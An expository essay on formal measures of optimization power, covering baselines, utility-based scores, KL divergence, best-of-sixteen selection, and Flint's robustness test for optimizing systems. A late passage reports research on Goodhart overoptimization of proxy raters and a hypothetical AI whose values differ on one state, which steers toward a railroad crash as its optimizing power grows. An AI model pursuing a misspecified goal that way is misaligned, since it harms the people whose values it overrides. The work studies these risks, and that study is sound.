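Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, makes a different objection in *Meaning and Agency* (2023). He returns to the friend who drives Yudkowsky to the airport. The baseline seems to be a friend who turns at random at each intersection, but Yudkowsky doesn't believe that his friend drives like this, because he expects whatever route his friend takes to end at the airport. To get the baseline, he has to forget that his friend is a capable driver while keeping the rest of his beliefs.

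In the three-block drive, the score depends on how much the passenger forgets. A passenger who trusts the driver but doesn't know the route gives each of the three successful plans a probability of 1/3. She is unsure about every turn but certain of arriving, so by her own beliefs the arrival scores zero. If she keeps her probabilities for the individual turns but forgets that the driver coordinates them, the chance of arriving is 5/27 and the score is 2.4 bits. If she also forgets that some turns are likelier than others, the score is 3.2 bits, the same as for random turns.

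Demski accepts that people can often do this easily, but he doubts that anyone could write a general procedure for it without including an "agency detector" that first draws a boundary around the agent. The measure would then only be useful for checking agents that the observer has already found.

A commenter replied that drawing the circle did not seem so strange. When he admires a friend's competence, he can compare what the friend did with what he imagines a typical person would have done in the same situation. In other cases the observer has nothing to forget. For example, a walker who climbs a hill expecting a natural forest and finds a grid of suburban houses can measure her surprise against what she believed a minute earlier. Demski agreed that people make such comparisons with meaningful results, but still doubted that a satisfying mathematical definition could work without a way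 to detect agents.

Demski's own proposal, which he calls "endorsement", uses the observer's actual beliefs. Alice sees Bob as optimizing for a goal if, after learning what Bob chose, she would make the same choice herself in pursuit of that goal. For example, if she doesn't know the town and learns that Bob turned right on his way to the supermarket, she would turn right too. She doesn't need to imagine Bob's absence to make this judgment.

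Endorsement gives only a yes or a no, so Demski adds a comparison. If Alice would follow Carol's choice even after learning Bob's, but not the other way around, she trusts Carol more. He expected this relation to be transitive but had not checked, and a reader found a counterexample. Alice has to guess the result of a hidden coin flip. Bob and Carol have both seen the coin, but Bob is right three times in four and Carol 99 times in 100. Dave guesses heads whenever Carol is wrong and tails whenever she is right, so his guess alone gives Alice no information about the coin. Alice would follow Carol over Bob and Bob over Dave. But she would not always follow Carol over Dave, because when Dave guesses heads, she knows Carol is wrong. Endorsement therefore avoids the artificial baseline but doesn't provide a scale to replace the bits.

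Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) proposes a baseline that is still measured in bits but doesn't require removing anything. The baseline is the average number of bits gained over a given time across a set of possible starting conditions. A system's "counterfactual optimization" is its own gain minus that average. If one starting condition in a hundred contains a working robot that gains 20 bits, and the rest gain nothing, the average is 0.2 bits and the robot's counterfactual optimization is 19.8 bits.

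If every starting condition in the set contained such a robot, the average would be 20 and the difference would be zero. The observer no longer has to draw a boundary around the robot, but still has to choose a set in which most starting conditions lack one. The commenter who defended a similar average against Demski accepted that this average needs a baseline over possible histories.

### Fixing the baseline with an experiment

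An experiment can measure the baseline without appealing to imaginary worlds. The builder sets up a messy room, puts the robot in, and records the result. Then she sets up the room the same way and records what happens without the robot. After enough repetitions, the share of rooms that are tidy without the robot gives the baseline probability. Medical researchers likewise use a control group because they can't know how a treated patient would have fared untreated.

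The experiment answers the complaint that the score is only a matter of opinion, because two people with different expectations can watch the same trials and get the same figure. It also partly answers Demski, since the builder needs to know only which object to leave out, not a theory of agents. She could remove the lamp, the carpet and the robot in turn and see which removal leaves the room untidy, although a part can be essential to a system without doing the optimizing.

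She still has to choose which rooms to use. They have to vary, or every trial without the robot might end identically and the score would again be zero or infinite. A score from student bedrooms would not apply to hospital wards. She also has to decide whether the control rooms are empty, contain a robot that is switched off, or have an owner who may tidy up. These decisions determine which fact about the world the experiment measures, but once she has made them, the answer doesn't depend on what she believes.

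Confirming a high score takes many trials. If none of 100 rooms without the robot turns out tidy, the builder can be 95% confident that the chance is below about 3%, which supports a score of at least five bits. To support 11 bits, she would need more than 6,000 rooms, none of them tidy. For results like the Toyota Corolla or a play by Shakespeare, no feasible number of trials would be enough, so the observer has to calculate the baseline from a model.

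For many of the most interesting systems, nobody can run the experiment. A biologist can weaken natural selection in a dish of bacteria by choosing at random which ones reproduce, but can't rerun the history of life on Earth that way, and an economist can't repeat the last century without markets. A model can replace the experiment in such cases. For natural selection, one suggestion is to take the mutations that arose in a population over some period and compare the actual population with imaginary ones that kept a random subset of them. Biologists could still disagree about how well those imaginary populations would have survived, and they couldn't test it directly.

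## Measuring optimization with a utility function

Even with an agreed baseline, a measure that uses only the ranking of outcomes can favor an action with lower expected utility. Suppose three outcomes, with utilities 0, 3 and 4, are equally likely without an optimizer. One action guarantees a utility of 3, and another gives an even chance of 0 or 4. The first has the higher expected utility, 3 against 2. But the three outcomes score 0, 0.58 and 1.58 bits of optimization power, so the first action scores 0.58 bits and the second averages 0.79. The second action also scores higher than doing nothing, which averages 0.72 bits but has a higher expected utility of 2.33.

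Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in 2012 with eight equally likely states worth 0 to 7. The second-best state scores two bits. An even chance of the best state (three bits) or the fourth best (one bit) also averages two bits. These scores stay the same if the states' values change but their order doesn't. If the best state is worth ten trillion instead of 7, the gamble is far better than the second-best state. If the second-best state is also raised to ten trillion minus one, it is far better than the gamble.

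Armstrong also tried counting every possible gamble as an outcome. There are infinitely many gambles, so a guarantee of the best state has probability zero among them and scores infinitely many bits. Averaging would then give an infinite score to a gamble that almost always produces the worst state but has a tiny chance of producing the best. He concluded that a gamble's score can't be an average of its outcomes' scores.

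His *How to measure optimisation power* makes the complaint practical by arguing that we need not fear an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's but only slightly better. A reader replied that this reflects the problem being solved rather than a fault in the measure. If half of all solutions achieve at least 99% of the possible value, one bit of optimization is enough to reach that level, and another hundred bits add almost nothing.

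One attempted fix, in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, replaces the share of probability with a share of utility. It measures each outcome's utility relative to the worst outcome, then calculates what fraction of the baseline's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. In the example, the best outcome supplies 4/7 of the total and scores 0.81 bits. Outcomes worth 3 or more supply all of it, so an outcome worth 3 scores zero. The gamble therefore still scores higher, with 0.40 bits compared to zero.

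This version is also fragile because it depends on how bad the worst outcome is, even if that outcome can't happen. Adding an impossible outcome worth −1,000 raises the best outcome's score from 0.81 to 1.58 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that such an addition could make the score arbitrarily low, but by their formula it brings the score close to Yudkowsky's.

### Six requirements and what they imply

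Later in 2023, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote down what a measure based on utility should satisfy. Let p be the baseline distribution, q the distribution of outcomes that an action produces, and u the utility function, with finitely many outcomes. They set six formal requirements:

1. A small change in p, q or u changes the score only slightly.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
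3. Adding the same number to every utility leaves the score unchanged.
4. An action that leaves expected utility at its baseline level scores zero.
5. An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
6. If a coin, fair or biased, decides between two actions, the combined score is the average of their scores, weighted by the coin's probabilities.

The second and third requirements are there because the unit and zero point of utility are arbitrary. The sixth comes from an analogy with Claude Shannon's information theory, in which each message carries some amount of information and the entropy of a source is the average of these amounts. A measure meets the sixth requirement only if each outcome has its own score and an action's score is the average of these. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also wanted the measure to be "interesting and not weird". They could not formalize this, but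 the measure should at least be more than expected utility under another name.

They proved that any measure meeting all six requirements is expected utility on a chosen scale. The proof has four steps:

- By the sixth requirement, the action's score is the average under q of some number v(x) for each outcome x. These numbers may depend on p and u, but not on q.
- By the fifth, averages of v must rank all gambles as averages of u do. Suppose an outcome's utility lies three quarters of the way from the worst to the best. It is then exactly as good as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of the best and a 1/4 chance of the worst, so its v must also lie three quarters of the way up. The same argument fixes every other outcome, so v = a·u + b, where a is positive. This is part of a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.
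- By the fourth, v must average zero under the baseline, which fixes b. The score is therefore a × (expected utility under q − expected utility under p).
- By the second and third, a must shrink in proportion when all utilities grow, and must stay the same when they all shift. It sets the unit, and by the first requirement it has to vary smoothly with p and u.

The result needs an exception that their statement omits, because no measure meets all six requirements if u may give every outcome the same utility. Under the second requirement, shrinking all utilities toward zero must leave the score unchanged, but under the first and fourth it must bring the score to zero. The proof therefore applies only when some outcomes are better than others.

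The observer can still choose the unit. Readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested two possibilities, the standard deviation of utility under the baseline and the gap between the baseline average and the best outcome. A third is the gap between the worst and best outcomes. For the example with utilities 0, 3 and 4, they give these scores:

| Unit | Certain 3 | Even chance of 0 or 4 |
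|---|---|---|
| Gap between worst and best outcome | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Standard deviation under the baseline | 0.39 | −0.20 |
| Gap between baseline average and best outcome | 0.40 | −0.20 |

The certain 3 gains twice as much as the gamble loses in every row, because all actions in the same problem share the same unit. The choice of unit therefore can't change which action scores highest or by what proportion. It matters only for comparing different problems, and one reader doubted that a universal scale for this could exist. He imagined two identical agents, one given an easy task and the other an impossible one. A measure could rate them equal because they are the same machine, or rate the first higher because it succeeds, but it can't do both.

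The result allows measures that break one of the six requirements, and several proposed measures do so. Yudkowsky's measure meets the second, third and sixth requirements but fails the first because of ties. As the utility of the outcome valued at 3 rises toward 4, the best outcome's score stays at 1.58 bits until the two utilities are equal, then drops to 0.58 bits.

One reader questioned the fourth and fifth requirements. If a menial job pays better than successfully robbing someone at gunpoint, a person who wants money scores higher for taking the job, although the robbery may be harder. The reply was that a measure might reasonably give credit only for useful optimization. The requirements are therefore much better suited to measuring how well an action served a goal than how difficult it was.

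### Altair's rate of improvement

Altair tried a measure based on utility in *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012). He compared two optimizers that achieve the same utility and have the same probability of a better outcome arising by chance. If some of the outcomes better than the second optimizer's are vastly better, its result seems less impressive because it missed them. If instead the worse outcomes are vastly worse, its result seems more impressive because it avoided them. Yudkowsky's formula gives both optimizers the same score in either case.

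Altair wanted a measure of optimization at each moment that is positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. He also wanted constant positive optimization to make expected utility grow exponentially, because he expected optimizers to use their gains to improve themselves. He tentatively settled on the rate of change of expected utility divided by the absolute value of expected utility. If this measure stays at 0.1 per year, a positive expected utility doubles about every seven years.

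This measure breaks the third requirement. Suppose an action raises expected utility from 100 to 200. Dividing the gain by the starting value gives a score of 1. If we add 900 to every utility, the same action raises expected utility from 1,000 to 1,100, and the score falls to 0.1. If expected utility starts at zero, the score is infinite.

Altair disliked the absolute value because it looked ad hoc, but he considered whether utility might have a natural zero. An AI needs hardware and energy, and evolution needed certain chemicals. A process with no resources can't do anything, so perhaps that state should have zero utility. This would add a natural zero that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not contain. A commenter preferred the plain rate of change. He thought exponential growth should come from growing optimization power, so it was a mistake to build it into the definition of constant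 power.

### Wentworth's code lengths

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth (2021) connects utility to bits through data compression. An efficient code uses short strings for common things and long strings for rare ones. Morse code, for example, has one symbol for "e" and four for "q". A code that is ideal for some probability distribution uses −log₂(m) bits for an outcome with probability m.

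Wentworth measures description length with a code based on the world the optimizer wants, whether or not that world is likely. A builder's code might assign a finished house a higher probability, and therefore a shorter description, than a pile of lumber. Turning the lumber into a house then shortens the description of the world.

A utility function gives such a code if each outcome's probability is proportional to 2 to the power of its utility. For utilities 0, 3 and 4, the weights are 1, 8 and 16, which total 25. The outcomes then take log₂(25/1), log₂(25/8) and log₂(25/16) bits to describe, or 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64. Each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit, so the action with the highest expected utility also has the shortest average description. The certain 3 takes 1.64 bits, and the gamble averages 2.64 because its expected utility is one unit lower.

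Doubling all the utilities gives weights of 1, 64 and 256. The certain 3 becomes a certain 6 and takes 2.33 bits, while the gamble takes 4.33 bits on average. The difference is now two bits, although the actions and preferences are the same. Wentworth acknowledges that each utility function has a different code for each choice of unit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that his translation is exact but does not measure optimization, because its extra bits are extra units of utility.

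A reader suggested that the unit might be real for some systems. An imperfect optimizer may choose better actions more often without always choosing the best, and how strongly it favors better actions could set the scale. Finding that scale for a particular system is difficult.

Wentworth's translation also splits the average description length into two parts. The first is the entropy of the outcomes, which measures how unpredictable they are. The second is a KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the actual distribution is from the desired one. For distributions q and m, it is

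D(q‖m) = sum of q(x) × log₂( q(x) / m(x) ) over all outcomes x

The divergence of q from m is the average number of extra bits needed to describe results from q with a code designed for m. It is never negative, and it is zero if q and m are the same. With the original utilities, the certain 3 and the gamble both have a divergence of 1.64 bits from the desired distribution. The gamble's extra bit comes entirely from its entropy, because it has two equally likely results. If physics or the setup of the problem fixes the entropy, only the divergence can change, so maximizing expected utility means making the world resemble the desired distribution as closely as possible.

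### Garrabrant's least disturbance

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that meets the first five requirements but not the sixth. It scores an action by the smallest disturbance to the baseline that would produce an expected utility at least as high as the action's. The size of a disturbance doesn't depend on whether it makes outcomes better or worse. Garrabrant measures it by the KL divergence D(p‖p′), where p is the baseline distribution and p′ is the disturbed one.

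With only two outcomes, each with probability 0.5 under the baseline, raising the better one to 0.9 costs

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1) = 0.74 bits

The divergence D(p‖p′) is infinite if the outcome is certain under p′, because the second term then divides by zero. With the order reversed, D(p′‖p) is 0.53 bits for a probability of 0.9 and one bit for certainty.

| Probability of the better outcome | Baseline first (Garrabrant) | Baseline second | Yudkowsky's average score |
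|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 | 1 |

Eliminating the last chance of failure thus earns enormous credit under Garrabrant's order, as it might from a reactor engineer, but very little under the reversed order.

With three or more outcomes, the measure also doesn't count wasted effort. Making the outcome with utility 3 certain in the original example changes the baseline drastically, since it rules out two outcomes that each had a probability of 1/3. But an optimizer could also get an expected utility of 3 by moving a sixth of the probability from the worst outcome to the best. This is the smallest disturbance that reaches that expected utility, at only 0.14 bits, so making the 3 certain also scores 0.14.

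When an action lowers expected utility, the score is negative, and its size is the least disturbance that would restore the baseline's expected utility. The gamble scores −0.02 bits, so Garrabrant's measure ranks the two actions correctly and also shows that the gamble does harm.

The measure's drawback is that individual outcomes no longer have scores. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a machine runs, and the machine raises the probability of the better of two outcomes from 0.5 to 0.9. Averaging the scores for the two cases gives 0.37 bits. But the better outcome has an overall probability of 0.7, and scoring that overall distribution gives only 0.13 bits. An observer who sees a single result can't assign it a share of either figure. The measure is therefore a poor fit for an event that happens once, but it works well for a machine whose distribution of results is known.

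### Keeping the best of sixteen answers

Suppose a language model writes sixteen independent answers to a prompt, and a rater keeps the best. The baseline is a single answer from the same model, so it is part of the system. Assume no two answers tie.

For any answer, let r be the probability that a fresh answer would rank at least as high. For a single random answer, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so −ln(r) behaves like the lifetime of a light bulb that never ages and lasts one year on average. The best of the sixteen answers has the smallest r and therefore the largest −ln(r), so it corresponds to the last of sixteen bulbs to fail. The first failure comes after 1/16 of a year on average, the next after another 1/15, and so on. The last bulb lasts 1/16 + 1/15 + … + 1/2 + 1 = 3.38 years on average. Dividing by ln(2) converts this to bits, so the expected optimization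 power is 4.88 bits.

To calculate the KL divergence, let s = 1 − r be the probability that a fresh answer ranks lower. The rater keeps an answer only if the other fifteen all rank lower, which has probability s¹⁵, and any of the sixteen could be the one kept. Selection therefore makes an answer 16 × s¹⁵ times as likely as it was under the model. The divergence is the average base-2 logarithm of this ratio over the kept answers, which equals log₂(16) plus fifteen times the average of log₂(s). As before, −ln(s) for the kept answer corresponds to the time until the first of sixteen bulbs fails, which averages 1/16. The divergence is therefore 4 − (15/16)/ln(2), or 2.65 bits.

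The simplest figure is the number of attempts expressed in bits, log₂(16) = 4. This is also the exact KL divergence of a different procedure, which draws at random from the best sixteenth of all possible answers. That draw has an expected optimization power of 5.44 bits, because every answer in the best sixteenth has at least 4 bits and the average is 1.44 bits higher. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar rule, the "quantilizer" (Taylor, 2016), as a way to build capable AI systems that do not optimize too hard.

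Optimization power measures how hard it would be to match the kept answer by chance, and a single answer with no selection already averages 1.44 bits. KL divergence measures how far selection has moved the distribution, so it is zero without selection. It doesn't distinguish selection for better answers from selection for worse ones. If the rater kept the worst of the sixteen answers, the divergence would still be 2.65 bits, while the expected optimization power would fall to 0.09 bits. Reversing the order of the two distributions would change the divergence for best-of-sixteen from 2.65 bits to 17.6, because the model often writes poor answers that selection almost never keeps.

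Ties lower the scores. If the model gives only two answers, each half the time, keeping the best of sixteen almost guarantees the better one, but both measures come to just under one bit. None of these figures measures how much better the kept answer is. Picking the best of sixteen nearly identical essays scores the same as picking the best of sixteen that range from useless to brilliant.

The rater may also rank answers by something other than what people want. Optimizing an imperfect stand-in for a goal can defeat the goal, an observation commonly called Goodhart's law. Cross and colleagues report that Gao and colleagues (2023) found regular patterns in how the resulting loss grows in GPT-3 language models, and that Kwa and colleagues (2024) derived conditions under which the loss is likely to become catastrophic in models trained on human feedback.

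### Power as a dial

Cross and colleagues define an optimizer without measuring its power from its results. In their definition, an optimizer is a rule that takes a starting distribution, a value function and a number k, and returns a new distribution. The number k is the optimizing power, and the rule has four properties:

1. When k is zero, the distribution stays as it was.
2. Raising k never lowers the expected value.
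3. As k grows without limit, the probability of exceeding any level below the highest possible value approaches 1.
4. As k grows without limit, the expected value approaches the highest possible value.

The last two conditions are equivalent if values are bounded above and below. Without an upper bound, a rule could meet the fourth but not the third by making worthless states almost certain and giving a tiny probability to states of ever greater value.

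The Boltzmann optimizer, for example, multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k × value), then rescales the results to total 1. With three equally likely states worth 0, 3 and 4, the best state has probability 0.33 when k is 0, 0.72 when k is 1, and over 0.9999 when k is 10. Among all distributions with the same expected value, the resulting distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the baseline, with the baseline as the second argument.

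Cross and colleagues' k is more like a dial setting than a quantity in bits. Doubling every value and halving k leaves the Boltzmann optimizer's results unchanged. Another rule that meets the definition puts all probability on a single best state whenever k exceeds zero. At k = 0.001, this rule already optimizes as strongly as possible, while the Boltzmann optimizer has barely any effect. The same k can therefore correspond to very different strengths of optimization in different optimizers.

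The definition is still useful for proving what happens as k grows, as Cross and colleagues do. In one of their examples, an AI controls two railroad switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a crash. The AI agrees on the first three but values the crash at 1. A Boltzmann optimizer with these values and equal starting probabilities lowers the expected human value from 0.5 to 0.26 when k is 10, and toward zero as k increases further. Their theorem for finite worlds covers every optimizer that meets the definition. It shows that such a catastrophe is possible if people consider no state perfect and the AI's values may differ from theirs on even one state.

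### Whether optimization needs utilities at all

Altair later moved away from his 2012 approach. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he argues that optimization is only the movement of a state up an ordering, and that utility functions belong to agents, which need them to choose between actions with uncertain results. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, doesn't have to make such choices because it just moves in whichever direction reduces a number. Neither does natural selection, in which organisms mutate at random and some die.

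He gives an example with five states, A < B < C < D < E. An agent in state C can choose a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, or a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The ordering alone doesn't determine which gamble is better. If the steps between states are equally large, the two gambles have the same expected utility. If E is more than one step better than D, and the other steps stay equal, the second gamble is better.

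The same example shows why it is difficult to remove utilities from the measure. If all five states are equally likely under the baseline, the first gamble averages 1.02 bits of optimization power and the second averages 1.39. As with the levers on the switch panel, comparing these averages means treating bits as utilities.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, from a 2024 research program called AI Safety Camp, argues that comparing optimizers will usually require numbers for the states, not just an ordering, because most interesting environments involve chance, at least as far as an observer can tell. Converting the ordering to bits provides these numbers, but it turns the comparison into ordinary maximization of expected reward. Altair's view is partly defensible here because he was working with deterministic systems. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a page by the research group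 Dovetail, accepts that an ordering can show that a system is moving upward, but says that comparing how strongly two systems optimize would typically require a probability measure or a utility function.

When outcomes don't depend on chance, an ordering is enough to compare two final states, but the observer still has to choose when to compare them. One system may reach a highly ranked state and then fall back, while another climbs slowly and stays there. An ordering is enough to find the best, worst or median state along each path, but not to average the states. In a note to the AI Safety Camp post, Altair writes that he never combines states over time, because once the later states are known, how good the earlier ones were no longer matters.

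## Testing whether a system recovers from disturbance

A system can reach a highly ranked state through luck or by repeating a fixed routine, and its result then scores as well as a skillful one. Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test that can tell these cases apart. In *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020), he defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move into a small target set of states from any state in a larger set, its basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. An observer can apply the definition in four steps:

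1. Draw a boundary around the whole system, including both the things that do the work and the things they work on.
2. Name the target set.
3. Name the basin of attraction, which has to be larger than the target set.
4. Let the system run, change something partway through, and see whether it still reaches the target set. Repeat with other starting states and other changes.

Flint differs from Yudkowsky mainly in the first step. Yudkowsky asks what would have happened without the optimizer, whereas Flint doesn't assume that an observer can separate the optimizer from the rest of the system. When a computer runs a program, Flint's system is the whole physical machine, not just the number that the program is improving.

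### Overwriting an estimate of the square root of two

Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It minimizes the function (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is √2 or −√2. Its slope is 4x(x² − 2). The program starts with an estimate of 1, multiplies the slope there by a small step size, subtracts the result from the estimate, and repeats until the slope is nearly zero.

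Flint uses a step size of 0.001, which takes more than 700 steps to get five decimal places right. A step size of 1/16 is much faster and gives a simple rule:

new estimate = x − x(x² − 2)/4

The first step from 1 gives 1 + 1/4 = 1.25. The table compares an undisturbed run with one in which somebody overwrites the estimate with 0.5 just after step 2.

| Step | Undisturbed run | Disturbed run |
|---|---|---|
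| 0 | 1.00000 | 1.00000 |
| 1 | 1.25000 | 1.25000 |
| 2 | 1.38672 | 1.38672, overwritten with 0.50000 |
| 3 | 1.41342 | 0.71875 |
| 4 | 1.41421 | 0.98530 |
| 5 | 1.41421 | 1.23881 |
| 6 | 1.41421 | 1.38293 |
| 7 | 1.41421 | 1.41318 |
| 8 | 1.41421 | 1.41421 |

The disturbed run takes four more steps but ends at the same number. Flint points out that this is unusual for a computer program. Overwriting an important variable in a running web server will probably crash it or make it return the wrong page.

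Flint's basin of attraction is too broad because it includes every number the computer can store. If somebody overwrites the estimate with 0, where the slope is also zero, the program stops and returns 0. If the new estimate is −1, the program ends at −1.41421. With a step size of 1/16, an estimate of 4 leads to −10, then 235, and then ever larger numbers of alternating sign. With Flint's smaller step size, this happens to estimates above about 22.4.

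A step size of 1/16 shortens the table but also shrinks the basin. The program still passes the test. Any positive estimate up to 2.44 leads back to √2, unless it is so close to zero that the program stops at once. With Flint's step size, the limit is about 15.8.

### Builders, trees, balls and satellites

Flint's second example is a group of people building a house in a sealed chamber that also contains their food, beds, lights, power supply, materials and blueprint. The target set is every arrangement in which a house matches the blueprint. If somebody removes a few walls at night, the builders put up new ones in the morning. The basin has limits here too, because thoroughly scrambling the atoms in the chamber would destroy the builders.

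A tree passes this test even though no one builds it. Flint imagines a sealed region, 100 meters in each direction, with fertile soil, air and a single tree. The basin includes every arrangement with a living tree or a viable seed, and the target set includes every arrangement in which the tree has reached its full size. Sawing off a branch changes the tree's final shape but doesn't stop it from growing to full size. Flint adds that a tree cut down at the base will sprout a new trunk, which is true of oaks and willows but not of most pines.

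A ball in a valley is a much simpler case. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if somebody pushes it sideways on the way down, but a barrier across the slope will stop it. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, and which can lift it over the barrier. He concludes that the ball with the robot is the stronger optimizing system, and that there is a continuous range between the two.

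The robot also creates new weaknesses, as Flint acknowledges. Changing one bit in its memory might disable it, and reversing a sign in its code might make it carry the ball to the top of the hill. Almost no change that small would stop a ball from rolling down by itself. The robot therefore makes the system more robust to barriers but less robust to tiny internal changes. Whether the system is more robust overall depends on how much weight an observer gives each kind of disturbance.

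Flint's examples of systems that fail the test include billiard balls and a satellite. If somebody moves one of several colliding balls a few inches, the balls will probably come to rest in a different arrangement. If somebody nudges a satellite, it goes into a slightly different orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one.

Both verdicts depend on the target set. Suppose the target is "all balls at rest", which is a tiny part of the balls' possible states. Friction brings the balls to rest from any starting state, even if someone moves one along the way. One of Flint's readers made a similar point about the satellite. Air resistance will eventually bring down a satellite in a low orbit, so it passes the test if the target is a pile of scrap on the ground. A satellite with thrusters that correct its course can instead pass the test with its original orbit as the target. The thrusters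 then help move the system toward its target and air resistance is a disturbance, but these roles are reversed when the target is the scrap pile.

Flint is not consistent about the satellite. In a later passage on the mathematics of such systems, he cites a satellite as an example of a system that loops through states in its target set. A failed test therefore rules out only the target that the observer named.

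### Three scales

Flint describes optimizing systems on three scales. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can recover from, and how large they can be. Duality is how clearly an observer can distinguish the part that optimizes from the part it changes. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target set while leaving it equally able to recover.

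| System | Recovers from | Duality | Change needed for a new target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root program | Many changes to the estimate, few to the code | High | One digit of the code |
| Ball in a valley | Changes in position and speed | Low | A new shape for the valley |
| Tree | Loss of leaves, branches and sometimes the trunk | None | The same genetic change in every cell |
| Robot that moves a vase | Many changes to the vase and the room | High | A few cells of the robot's memory |

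In the square-root program, changing the 2 in the slope formula x(x² − 2) to a 3 makes the estimates converge on 1.73205, the square root of three. Changing the few numbers in the robot's memory that store its target location would similarly redirect the robot. But somebody would have to alter the genes in all of a tree's cells at once to change the shape of its leaves.

The scales are partly independent. A tree can survive more damage than any robot Flint knew of in 2020, but it has no separate part that does the optimizing and is much harder to retarget. Systems with high duality are often unevenly robust, since they may cope well with changes to the object and badly with changes to the engine. Flint's example is a self-driving car, which can recover if somebody moves it to another part of the road but not if they alter critical code in its computer.

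None of the scales has a unit. Flint suggests counting the dimensions along which a system can recover, but the count depends on how the observer describes the system. The ball's position counts as one dimension if the observer records only its distance from the bottom, and three if the observer records its coordinates.

### One result or many runs

Yudkowsky's measure can score a single past event. With the record of a chess game, an ordering of outcomes and a baseline, an observer can calculate how improbable the winner's result was. To find out whether the winner would still have won if the opponent had moved differently, the observer needs other games or a good model of the winner.

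The two results can differ, as in the three-block drive to the supermarket. One driver knows the town, while another follows written directions: straight, straight, right. On an ordinary day both arrive, and each scores about 3.2 bits against a baseline of random turns.

Suppose the city closes one block, and both drivers hear about it before they leave. The three routes that reach the supermarket in time use seven blocks in total. Whichever of these is closed, at least one route remains open, so the driver who knows the town always arrives. The driver with the list gets stuck in three of the seven cases. An observer who saw only a day with no closures could not tell the drivers apart.

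The verdicts can also differ in the other direction. A space probe that rolls into a crater passes Flint's test if it would roll back after a push, but its arrival scores almost nothing for an observer who knows about the crater.

One reader objected that Flint's test excludes some programs that clearly optimize. For example, a program could find the lowest point of (x² − 2)² by algebra. It would solve 4x(x² − 2) = 0 to find where the slope is zero, compare the solutions and print √2, the positive one of the two best. Such a program has no running estimate to overwrite, because it never improves a guess step by step.

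Another reader asked why the computer's initial state couldn't serve as the starting point. It could, and the test would then apply. But the program would probably fail it, because no later step would correct a change to an intermediate line of the algebra. Yet the program's answer is just as good as gradient descent's. Recovery therefore can't be a requirement for optimization in the ordinary mathematical sense, and Flint's test picks out a narrower class of systems.

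### How small the target has to be

Flint requires the target set to be small compared with the basin, which excludes a bottle cap that only keeps water where it already is, but he doesn't say how much smaller it has to be. Suppose a device turns on the first of ten switches whenever that switch is off and leaves the other nine alone. It brings all 1,024 possible settings into a target set of 512, which is smaller than the basin, though few people would call half the basin small.

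A reader asked whether a target set with one state fewer than the whole space would be enough, and suggested using the ratio of the two sizes as a measure. Expressed in bits, the ratio is 1 bit for the device that controls a single switch, 10 bits for a device that turns on all ten, and about 0.001 bits for a target with only one setting fewer than the basin. Using the ratio removes the need for a cutoff, but it brings back Yudkowsky's measure, with a baseline in which every state in the basin is equally likely. The observer again has to decide which states to count, and how to compare sizes when the states vary continuously.

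Flint also states his definition in three ways that are not equivalent. The first requires a physically closed system and a small target set. The second also requires a small target set but refers only to "some part of the universe". The third requires only that the basin be larger than the target set. The device that turns on one switch meets the third version but probably fails the other two. A tree in an ordinary forest fails the first because it gets its light from outside the system.

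Another problem with the closed system is that anything in a sealed chamber eventually runs out of power and decays. Flint proposes that the observer either allow an outside power source, which means the system is no longer closed, or require the system to reach its target by a stated time.

A reviewer of Flint's essay argued that the words "despite perturbations" are redundant, because a system that is still in its basin after a disturbance will, by definition, reach the target. In the square-root table, for example, the disturbed run after step 2 is identical to a new run that starts at 0.5. The reviewer added that Flint's definition is essentially that of an attractor, a standard concept in the mathematics of systems that change over time.

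The argument works for a single disturbance but not for repeated ones. If somebody resets the estimate to 0.5 after every second step, the program never gets past 0.98530 once the resets begin, although every estimate is in the basin. An observer therefore has to specify how often disturbances occur as well as how large they are.

### An application to the Game of Life

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, and Ramana Kumar made parts of the test more precise in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021). Mathematician John Conway's Game of Life takes place on an infinite grid of square cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. The game suits the test because it has precise rules but no built-in boundary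 between a system and its surroundings.

Krakovna and Kumar match some of Flint's examples with patterns on the grid. A "glider", a small group of cells that moves diagonally, is like a satellite because it doesn't recover its path after a collision. An "eater" is like a ball in a valley because it can absorb a glider that hits it and then return to its original shape. They also imagine a mobile eater, which would be like the ball with the robot because it would look for other patterns to absorb.

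To define robustness, they place a pattern p into a context c, which is a grid with other live cells around it. Let c(p) be the combined grid, F one step of the game, and P a set of grids that count as reaching the target. Then:

p is robust for P within a set of contexts C if, for every c in C, at least one of the grids c(p), F(c(p)), F(F(c(p))), … is in P

For example, p can be an eater, C can be the contexts that contain only gliders heading toward it, and P can be a grid with only the eater left. The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts in which p is robust for P.

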